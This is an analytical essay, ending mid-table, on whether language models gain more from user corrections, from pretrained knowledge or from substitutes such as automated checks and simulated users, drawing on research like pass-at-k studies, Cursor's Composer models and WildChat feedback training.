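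Silver and Sutton don't share Nadella's enthusiasm for corrections. They object to training on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. A model trained this way can't discover anything better than the expert can recognise. Silver and Sutton prefer rewards grounded in consequences. For example, an expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging it, whereas someone who bakes the cake and reports that it tasted good is giving grounded feedback.

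By that standard, the lawyer's edit is also prejudgement, because no court has tested either version of the clause. Grounded feedback would be the other side's signature or a judge's ruling, which the company running the model rarely sees. A code editor, by contrast, can record whether the accepted code later ran without errors.

Jin and colleagues call for a shift towards learning from ordinary conversations with real users, both to improve models' general ability and to fit them to the individual. They expect, but have not yet shown, that a model in continuous use, learning from each day's conversations, would improve much more than the models in their experiments, which learned from a fixed log.

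An older business argument is that the advantage from user data reinforces itself. Van Hautte (2024), in *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on*, compared chatbots with search engines. Google attracted more users, learned from their behaviour, improved its results and attracted still more users. Nadella himself had testified in 2023 that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was worse than Google, and attributed the difference to data. Van Hautte, who co-founded the AI start-up TechWolf, predicted that developers with large user bases would pull ahead during the rest of 2024 and that companies such as Mistral and Cohere might fall behind.

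Events didn't follow that timetable. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, dates the smallest gap between open-weight and closed models to about January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had far fewer users than ChatGPT at the time. The comparison with search may also be weak, because a search engine depends on learning which link people choose for each of billions of queries, while a language model can answer many new questions from knowledge it already has.

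### Is general knowledge becoming common?

The case for interactions depends on general knowledge being cheap and widely available, and the evidence for that is that open-weight models are only a short time behind proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores the best proprietary models had already achieved. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The average difference in score was 8 points, similar to the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

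How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert judges that closed models have so far been more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. He thinks Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmark scores than their American competitors.

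Free models also aren't necessarily widely used. In a 2025 report, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that open-weight models made up 11% of business usage, down from 19% a year before, based partly on a survey of about 500 American decision-makers. In July 2026 the cloud company Vercel said that open models made up 29% of the traffic through its AI gateway. These figures cover populations too different to show a trend, but both suggest that businesses still use closed models for most of their work.

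General knowledge would be fairly easy to obtain even if the gap were ten months, so this part of the argument holds up. But the same lag also counts against the view that user data gives a developer a lasting lead. Benchmarks measure the finished model, including whatever it learned from users. If Moonshot, with far fewer users than OpenAI, can match the leaders' earlier scores within about three months, user data can't be giving those leaders a much longer advantage on the skills that benchmarks test.

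That inference has two gaps. Open-weight developers may have gained some of the benefit of user data through distillation, since a model's outputs partly reflect the feedback used to train it. The benefit may also lie outside the benchmarks, as Lambert expects. He argues that access to real work has become a key source of improvement now that training relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex give closed laboratories that access, and could let them train directly on what users do. He calls this the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories could dominate open-weight models.

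### What Microsoft and Palantir sell

Nadella recommends that firms keep their corrections, tests and adapted models inside a boundary they control, and that they stay able to switch between AI suppliers. Microsoft sells products for both purposes. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Microsoft has also invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It therefore profits both from the laboratories Nadella criticises and from the remedy he recommends. *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (Battelle, 2026) notes that a week before Nadella's June essay, Microsoft had announced its own AI models for businesses under the slogan "hill climbing machines", which Nadella also used for the learning loops he recommended.

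Microsoft's own subsidiary GitHub also began training on individual programmers' Copilot sessions in April 2026, less than three months before Nadella published his warning. Battelle agrees with Nadella about control but wants to replace "the firm" with "the individual" throughout his argument. That change would fit the facts better, because AI developers train by default on individuals' chats much more often than on firms' chats.

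Karp told CNBC that he profits from the customers' distrust. Palantir sells software that sits between a customer's data and whichever model the customer chooses. He was on the programme to discuss a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, and Palantir's shares rose about 9% that day, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) describes the company as both competing and cooperating with the laboratories, since it trains no frontier models but wants to be the platform through which businesses use them.

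These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they explain why the executives stress the danger of sending corrections to OpenAI or Anthropic and say less about storing them with Microsoft or Palantir. The researchers have interests too. Several of Jin's co-authors work at Meta, which has billions of users to learn from.

### What the laboratories' contracts allow

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have answered Nadella directly. Their standing reply is their business terms, which by default bar training on business data. ConductAtlas' *Default no training on business data* (2026) recorded this default in OpenAI's policy in July.

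Friedman's *Closed Source AI Models are not Trojan Horses* gives the most careful rebuttal of Nadella's essay. It distinguishes four activities that Nadella tends to conflate. A supplier has to process a prompt to answer it. It may then retain the prompt, often to detect abuse. It may also learn about its customers broadly, from usage statistics and support requests. Training comes last. For one correction to change a general model, the supplier must log it, keep it, select it and include it in a later training run. Standard business contracts generally forbid such training unless the customer agrees.

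Friedman notes that the exception for rating buttons applies to businesses too, although Anthropic lets a firm's administrators switch the buttons off. OpenAI also takes broad rights over feedback that customers volunteer. The contracts therefore protect a conversation only until someone deliberately gives feedback on it, which is when it becomes most useful for training.

Data retention rules have also been changing, for reasons unrelated to training. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic required businesses that wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, while OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping customers' data.

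Fish (2026), in *Alex Karp was right*, thinks suppliers' promises not to train on customer data leave a gap. OpenAI promises not to train on "Customer Content", which its agreement defines as the customer's input and the model's output. But reasoning models also generate long intermediate notes, which the customer pays for but never sees in full. Fish compares the supplier to a consultant who fills a notebook with calculations from a client's confidential forecast, gives the client a one-sentence answer and keeps the notebook. The agreement doesn't clearly state whether the intermediate notes count as output.

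If Fish is right about the wording, the unclear definition could let companies train on users' corrections. After the lawyer types "You can't cap injury claims here", the model will probably restate the point in its hidden reasoning before it begins the new draft. But an unclear definition doesn't show that anyone trains on hidden reasoning, and Fish offers no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic does. He also has a commercial interest, since he heads Ditto, which sells software for running applications without the cloud.

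Nadella claims that models learn from firms' corrections. For firms on standard business terms, that is mostly false as a description of what suppliers may do, though it is much closer to the truth for consumers. Customers can't inspect a model's weights to check that a supplier has kept its word, so they rely on trust, audits and the threat of a lawsuit. Friedman thinks dependence on one supplier is the larger danger for firms, and he largely agrees with Nadella about that.

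The contracts also weaken the comparison with Arrow. The engineer and the brewer had no agreement when the secret came out, but a firm and its AI supplier already have one. A ban on training can provide some of the protection that Nadella wants from a new equivalent of the patent.

### The case for stored knowledge

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, gave the opposing view its best-known form. Under their "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, make a similar argument about verifiable rewards. The practical guide that calls reinforcement learning a sculptor and not a source belongs on this side as well. The argument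 runs as follows:

1. Nearly all of a model's facts and skills come from pretraining.
2. Training on feedback makes some of the model's existing answers more likely and others less likely.
3. A model needs stored knowledge even to understand a correction and apply it to a new case.
4. Without user feedback, a developer could still make a decent assistant from a modest number of examples. Without stored knowledge, no amount of feedback would help.

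On this view, stored knowledge is the more valuable asset in the sense that it contributes more in total. That doesn't directly contradict Nadella, who is concerned with what is scarce. But the two sides do disagree about whether feedback can give a model an ability it lacked, because if the model already had the know-how, it can't have learned it as a secret from a customer.

Silver and Sutton's own history of the field gives this view some support. Programs that learned from experience mastered closed games such as backgammon, chess, Go and poker, but that success didn't carry over to open-ended problems in the real world. Most researchers turned to models trained on human text because they could do a wide range of tasks.

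The difficulty is defining what a model "already has". Suppose a model gives the right answer to a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. The ability is there in principle, but no customer would notice it. If training raises the rate to nine in ten, a researcher may say this brought out existing knowledge, even though the customer now has a model that can do something new.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would struggle to achieve that improvement, because it can reward only answers the model gives. In 16 attempts at a problem, the model has about a 0.16% chance of producing the right answer at least once. A user can supply that answer by typing it in. This is a good argument for the value of interactions, but it applies only to corrections and edits, because a thumbs-up on an answer the model already gave doesn't show it anything it couldn't write.

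Commercial interests are less visible here, because most of the argument comes from research papers. Many of the *LIMA* researchers worked at Meta, which would have had more to gain from the opposite conclusion because it has so many users. Companies that have spent heavily on pretraining have a reason to like the argument. So do publishers and authors who want payment for their text, since their case is stronger if a model gets most of its ability from text.

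### The case for substitutes

The remaining position accepts that feedback improves models and denies that it has to come from users:

1. A training algorithm needs a score or a comparison that follows quality, and it works the same way whatever the source.
2. Mechanical checks, AI judges, simulated users and paid experts can all supply such scores.
3. A developer can order this feedback for the exact skills and the exact version of the model that need it, while users send whatever their day happens to produce.
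4. Users' judgments can be wrong, and a model trained to satisfy them may never do better than they can recognise.

If this is right, user data can't be worth more to a developer than the cheapest substitute of equal quality, however rare the data is.

Silver and Sutton's argument also fits this view. Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, without any ratings from users.

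They leave users a smaller role in tasks without such a checker. A person could state a goal such as getting fitter, and a reward function would turn it into measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The person's occasional reports of satisfaction would then correct the choice of measurements. They write that in this scheme "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning."

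Others who hold this view favour different substitutes for user interactions. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed constitutional AI, in which an AI judge compares answers using a written list of principles, chiefly to make a model's answers less harmful. *UserRL* (2025), from Salesforce's research group, trains agents with language models that play the part of users, and describes these simulators as scalable and practical. It also found that practice with simulated users didn't help much until the agents had been trained on worked examples, as someone who credits stored knowledge would expect.

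A simulated user is also built from stored knowledge, so it can raise only the problems its model can generate. It might object to a vague liability clause, but it couldn't report that three insurers rejected the clause last month unless somebody told it. Mechanical checks work only where a program can detect success. Paid experts can judge almost anything, but a developer has to guess which questions to ask them, and real users reveal those questions for free.

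Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company built around learning from experience, with a reported seed round of about $1 billion. Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses, many of which won't let it train on their customers' conversations. Mercor's business depends on laboratories continuing to pay experts.

The laboratories don't seem to have settled on one source. Anthropic says it has human reviewers compare several answers for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. It also pioneered AI judges, and since 2025 it has asked consumers for permission to train on their chats. It would have had little reason to risk annoying users with that request if it thought they were fully replaceable. But storing and searching chats costs little compared with training a model, so the decision shows only that Anthropic expects the chats to be worth something.

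### Where the predictions differ

The three positions can be tested because they lead to different expectations on four points.

| Disputed point | Case for interactions | Case for stored knowledge | Case for substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does feedback add ability? | Yes, when corrections contain know-how missing from public text | Rarely; it makes existing abilities more reliable | Yes, if the model can make many attempts and get a sound score for each |
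| How much usable signal do conversations hold? | A lot, mostly in corrections | Enough to improve manner and fit, with little new knowledge | Some, but made-to-order feedback is cleaner |
| Does approval track quality? | Well enough when the user is competent and has used the answer | Only as far as users can already tell good answers from bad | Often poorly, so training needs independent checks |
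| Can rivals substitute for the data? | No, and the leader's advantage grows with use | Mostly, because a strong base model needs little feedback | Yes, at a price that falls as models improve |

The most informative test of whether feedback adds ability is to compare a model before and after training, giving the earlier version many attempts at each problem. If the earlier version eventually solves everything the trained one solves, feedback has mostly made existing answers more frequent. If training on lawyers' edits enables a model to draft clauses that it never got right in thousands of earlier attempts, the edits have added to its abilities.

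WildChat's message counts show that user messages are plentiful, so the dispute about signal is only partly about quantity. The harder question is how much a model improves after training on them, compared with training on the same number of answers from paid annotators or an AI judge. Nadella's argument also depends on the improvement coming from content that the model couldn't have found elsewhere. Shorter answers and better formatting would be equally consistent with the case for stored knowledge.

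The case for interactions is weakest where it relies on users' approval. If a developer trains one model on users' ratings and another on independent checks, both should become more accurate as long as ratings track quality. If ratings don't track quality, the first model will become more popular while its accuracy stalls or falls, and more ratings will make the problem worse. Nadella can partly avoid this objection because he relies more on corrections by skilled employees than on ratings by the general public, though even skilled employees may miss a well-worded mistake when they are tired.

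Competition between developers should show whether user data can be replaced. If it can't, open-weight models should fall further behind closed ones, and fastest in work that people do inside closed products, such as long coding sessions. The gap on ordinary benchmarks might still stay at three or four months. If substitutes are good enough, a developer with few users should be able to keep up on real work too by spending more on checks, simulations and experts.

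## Does feedback add ability or bring out what the model already knows?

People on both sides of this question still cite two early experiments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 base models of several sizes on worked examples and people's comparisons of model answers. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time.

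By that measure, feedback helped more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But the raters were judging how well each answer did what the prompt asked, and nobody had trained GPT-3 to do that. A base model that continues a question with more questions will lose such a comparison however much it knows. InstructGPT also lost some ability during the training. Its scores fell on several standard tests of reading and translation, and the team mixed pretraining text back in to limit the loss.

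InstructGPT is also weak evidence for the value of users' feedback. Many of its prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, but the feedback came from about 40 hired contractors, who wrote worked examples and compared the model's answers.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without human preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65%. In a separate test, increasing the number of examples from 2,000 to 32,000 did not improve a smaller model's answers. But adding 30 sample conversations to the original 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

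The two results are compatible because the teams measured different things. Ouyang and colleagues showed how much post-training matters by comparing a model that had it with a raw one. Zhou and colleagues compared finished assistants, which shows how few examples a good base model needs. Their base model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, versus about 300 billion for GPT-3. Neither team tested whether post-training lets a model solve problems it could never solve before.

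### Giving the model many attempts

Researchers usually test for new ability with a measure called pass-at-k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass-at-k averages this figure over all the problems in the test. Suppose the test has ten problems, and a base model has a 10% chance of solving each on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three.

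| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 8 | 57% | 70% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 70% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves about six times as many problems as the base model. The base model overtakes it at 12 attempts and eventually solves nearly all of them, while the trained model never solves more than seven. Most customers would still prefer the trained model, because they can't easily pick the right answer out of 64 candidates.

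Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models, mostly from the Qwen family, with versions trained on verifiable rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better on one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one programming test, the trained model solved 28% of the problems on the first attempt and the base model 24%. After 128 attempts, the trained model had solved 43% and the base model about 50%. The researchers concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but had also made it lose some of the rarer ones. Distillation did extend the range of problems a model could solve, because it brought in reasoning from a stronger model.

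One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues used the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. By that stricter count, reinforcement learning improved results at every number of attempts. But guessing can't explain all of the earlier finding, since a program rarely passes a set of software tests by luck.

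### How training can produce something new

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia, argues instead that earlier experiments stopped too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, results over many attempts stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The starting model was small, and DeepSeek had already used distillation to teach it to reason, so a large base model might respond differently.

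Repetition partly explains how a model can learn something new from scores on its own answers. In the earlier example with the lawyer's clause, a reward gap of 1 multiplied the odds of the better answer by about 7.4, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented any larger change. The Nvidia team periodically replaced that starting model with a recent copy of the trained one, which let the odds multiply again. If each round multiplied the odds by the same 7.4, an answer that started with a 1 in 10,000 chance would have only a 0.07% chance after one round but a 69% chance after five.

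Models can also combine skills. Suppose a problem has three steps and the model gets each right 5% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 8,000 attempts, too rarely to learn much from practising it. If practice on easier problems first raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the full problem 73% of the time without any practice on it.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, so that none could have been in the model's pretraining data, and taught the model what each one did. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, rewarding only a correct final answer. Afterwards the model could solve some problems that combined more than two. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't have this effect, and neither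 did training the model to imitate correct solutions to the two-function problems.

Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (not the Yue of the earlier study) went further in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by pretraining small models on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning added real ability only on tasks slightly beyond what the model could already do. Skills carried over to an unfamiliar setting only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting.

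Feedback therefore seems able to add ability sometimes. A model trained on scores can learn to combine skills it already has into new ones, although it has to get the basic skills from somewhere else. These experiments mostly used mechanical checks, though, so they don't test edits and written corrections, which work more like distillation with the user as teacher.

### Pretraining has not run out

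The case for interactions also assumes that general knowledge has become common among rival models. This would be more plausible if pretraining had stopped improving models, because rivals would soon catch up and stay level. But figures OpenAI released in November 2026 suggest that pretraining still improves them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed loss as a common measure by which laboratories could agree to slow down.

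Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

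Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Whether this pace will last is less clear. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once, which would make the recent drop partly a one-off. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may have produced the bend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI calls the test set small. If gw is right, though, pretraining could still produce large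 gains once OpenAI managed to scale it.

A model's loss can fall because the model is larger, the algorithm is better or the company has selected better from text it already had, so a lower loss doesn't show that another page of text has become more valuable. A model's knowledge can therefore keep improving while one more ordinary web page adds almost no value. Companies with the skill and computing power to improve pretraining benefit from this, but publishers may gain very little.

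### How much came from outside pretraining

OpenAI's figures also show that a model can improve a lot while its pretraining loss barely changes. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same argument in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. His main comparison, reported in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index.

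| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four models but scored well below o3. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss.

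In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how common such gains are. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, then fitted a line that predicts capability from loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of their improvement (with a margin of error from 35% to 75%) came from something other than better text prediction. The result barely changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code.

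Not all of that half should be credited to feedback. Heavier reinforcement learning, more computing at answer time and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. METR has also suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. That could explain why OpenAI's loss improved sharply in 2026 while the capability indexes kept to their earlier trend.

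How much of the rest comes from user feedback is unknown, and the share may be small, since much of the training for reasoning uses automated checks. The index scores also can't settle whether training adds new ability, because they don't show whether GPT-4o would have found o3's answers in a thousand attempts.

Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other training methods are mostly "harnessing" it. He may be right about where the ability comes from, but Kaplan's figures show that these other methods can increase a model's usefulness more than a better base model would. Without them, the base models behind GPT-4o and o3 would have been nearly equal in value.

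### Cursor's borrowed base model

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It had many skilled people using AI for real work, a resource Nadella considers scarce, but no large general model of its own. Its Composer models are therefore a useful test of what interaction data can do without stored knowledge.

Cursor started Composer 2, released in March 2026, from an existing model rather than trying to build one from interaction data. That model was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot with about a trillion parameters. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says the company first continued the pretraining, mostly on code, at almost the scale of pretraining itself. It then ran reinforcement learning on a very large number of tasks in simulations of its own editor. The first Composer had relied mainly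 on reinforcement learning, and Cassano attributes the quality of the second to an emphasis on both continued pretraining and reinforcement learning.

In his account, continued pretraining taught Composer about software libraries, common code patterns and the world in general. But a model that learns only to predict code picks up incorrect code along with correct code and can't distinguish the two. Reinforcement learning taught Composer to write correct code consistently and to use the editor's tools.

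Cassano also has a theory that could reconcile Yue and colleagues with the Nvidia team, though he says nothing backs it up yet. A base model has been trained on answers by both experts and confused students, so it has to infer which to imitate on a given problem. He suggests that a little reinforcement learning trains it to imitate the experts, which improves results quickly. With far more computing, the model enters a second phase and begins to reason in new ways. If he is right, short experiments would mostly capture the first phase.

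Cursor also trains Composer on users' reactions to its work, but only after these other stages. Cassano says that user feedback can't create a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it any feedback. A model therefore needs stored knowledge to attract users as well as to learn from their feedback.

Composer 2.5 kept the Kimi K2.5 base. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Cursor trained it on 25 times as many machine-generated tasks as Composer 2. It scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, just behind GPT-5.5 at 65 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 67. Cursor, a much smaller company than OpenAI or Anthropic, had nearly matched them at coding using a base model built by another company. By then, Cursor had also begun to train new models from scratch on hardware from SpaceX, which had obtained the right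 to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

At the start, then, Cursor lacked stored knowledge. It could get plenty of text, since a great deal of code is publicly available on GitHub, but it couldn't easily get the computing power and time to turn that text into a trained model. Cassano says that starting from pretraining would have delayed a useful product for a very long time, and that Cursor has tens of thousands of processors while the big laboratories have millions. Moonshot had already put the necessary computing power and time into training a model.

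The decision to train from scratch is harder to interpret. Cassano compares a model to a storage drive with limited space and wants to use all of it for software engineering in Cursor. Kimi K2.5 contains much that a programmer will never need. Cursor may also have wanted to stop depending on Moonshot, or may simply have used SpaceX's hardware because it was available. Whichever reason mattered most, a company with plenty of interaction data chose to spend heavily on pretraining as soon as it could.

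Some of Cursor's interaction data may have become stored knowledge too. When the podcast's host suggested that access to so much code let Cursor train at nearly pretraining scale, Cassano agreed, although Cursor hasn't disclosed what the data contained. The code in a user's session can teach a model about software, as any other text can, and the user's decision to keep or delete a suggestion teaches it which code is good. A single log can therefore serve as both pretraining text and feedback.

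### Why each asset makes the other more useful

The formula for reinforcement learning helps explain why Cursor wanted both user interactions and the knowledge already in a model. Feedback multiplies the odds of a good answer, so its effect depends on how often the model already gives one. The table applies the multiplier of 7.4 to three starting points.

| Chance of a good answer before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
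|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.06 |
| 25% | 71% | 46 |
| 95% | 99.3% | 4.3 |

If better pretraining raises a model's chance of success on a task from 0.01% to 25%, the same feedback becomes hundreds of times more useful, so pretraining and feedback are complements. If pretraining raises the chance from 25% to 95%, most of the benefit of feedback disappears, so they are substitutes. As base models improve, corrections should therefore become less valuable on routine requests and more valuable on tasks at the edge of a model's ability.

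The assets also compete for a company's resources. A processor that is pretraining one model can't run reinforcement learning on another, and Cassano's storage drive has limited space. But a company that spent its whole budget on one of the assets would usually end up with a worse model.

Stored knowledge contributes more overall. Every experiment described here depended on pretraining, and most used no feedback from real users. The value of adding more knowledge or more user feedback depends on what a company lacks. Cursor had users and needed a base model. A developer with a strong base model but few programmers among its customers would probably learn more from Cursor's logs than from another trillion tokens of web text. Cursor also controls who gets those logs, unlike Kimi K2.5, which any rival can download.

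## Training on ordinary conversations: methods and results

Cursor's logs are private, so outside researchers measuring what user feedback adds to a model mostly train on WildChat, the public log of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They have used it to rewrite answers that drew complaints, to score the individual words of those answers, and to build a reward model that predicts how users will react. Each approach has improved small models, but much the same training without the users' feedback also improves them. In the best-controlled study, training without the feedback produced nearly all of the gain on general tests.

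### Rewriting the answer that drew a complaint

Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). When a user has complained about an answer, it works like this:

1. A language model picks out follow-up messages in which the user repeats a request and adds feedback, such as "You can't cap injury claims here."
2. From the user's message history, a model writes a profile of up to five preferences. The lawyer's might mention English law and short sentences.
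3. The model in training rewrites its earlier answer to meet the complaint.
4. A reward model scores the original and the rewrite with the profile in view. The researchers discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower. They also drop pairs with a very large gap in score, because such gaps often come from vague requests.
5. DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrite, with the profile included in the prompt.

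Many requests draw no complaint, so another version of the method works without one. The model writes 64 answers to a single request, the reward model scores each answer using the user's profile, and DPO trains the model to prefer the best answer over the worst. The user never saw any of these answers, so the scores are guesses about what they would have liked, based on what they wrote in other conversations.

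The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. To avoid training it on the output of OpenAI's models, they kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama rewrite the answers. The users' complaints were therefore about ChatGPT answers that were no longer in the training data. For example, if ChatGPT had left out the injury exception but Llama had included it, the lawyer's complaint would no longer have applied. The filter in step 4 probably removes some of these mismatches, but not all.

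For the main test, the researchers held back the last five conversations from each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones and picked the one the user might have preferred. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 52.0% after training on rewrites, and 51.3% after training on ranked answers. Ten human judges preferred the trained models' answers to the original Llama's about 73% of the time.

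### Scoring each word in hindsight

A rewritten answer may differ from the original in ways that have nothing to do with the complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original answer and comparing each token's probability with and without the user's follow-up in the prompt. The score of a token is the logarithm of the ratio:

score = ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

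For the user who wanted only YES or NO and got "YES, water is wet", the scores might look like this. The probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.41 |
| The comma after it | 0.7 | 0.05 | −2.64 |

Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable, in proportion to the score. Here the push against the comma is more than six times as strong as the push towards "YES". In effect, the method uses the model's predictions with the complaint in its prompt to train the same model to answer without the complaint, so it learns to give the bare answer the first time. The researchers call this method self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO).

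The prompt's wording matters because a complaint about extra words is good evidence that the answer contained them. A model that merely predicted the transcript would therefore make "water is wet" more probable. The prompt avoids this by presenting the follow-up as a future message and instructing the model to use it as guidance. When the follow-up is unrelated to the answer, the scores stay close to zero. The researchers tested this with a user who received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4. Frequent changes of subject in a log therefore do less damage than one might expect.

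Four small models were trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contain about 50,000 exchanges with a follow-up. The table shows each model's scores before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
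| Olmo3-7B (fine-tuned) | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B (after DPO) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

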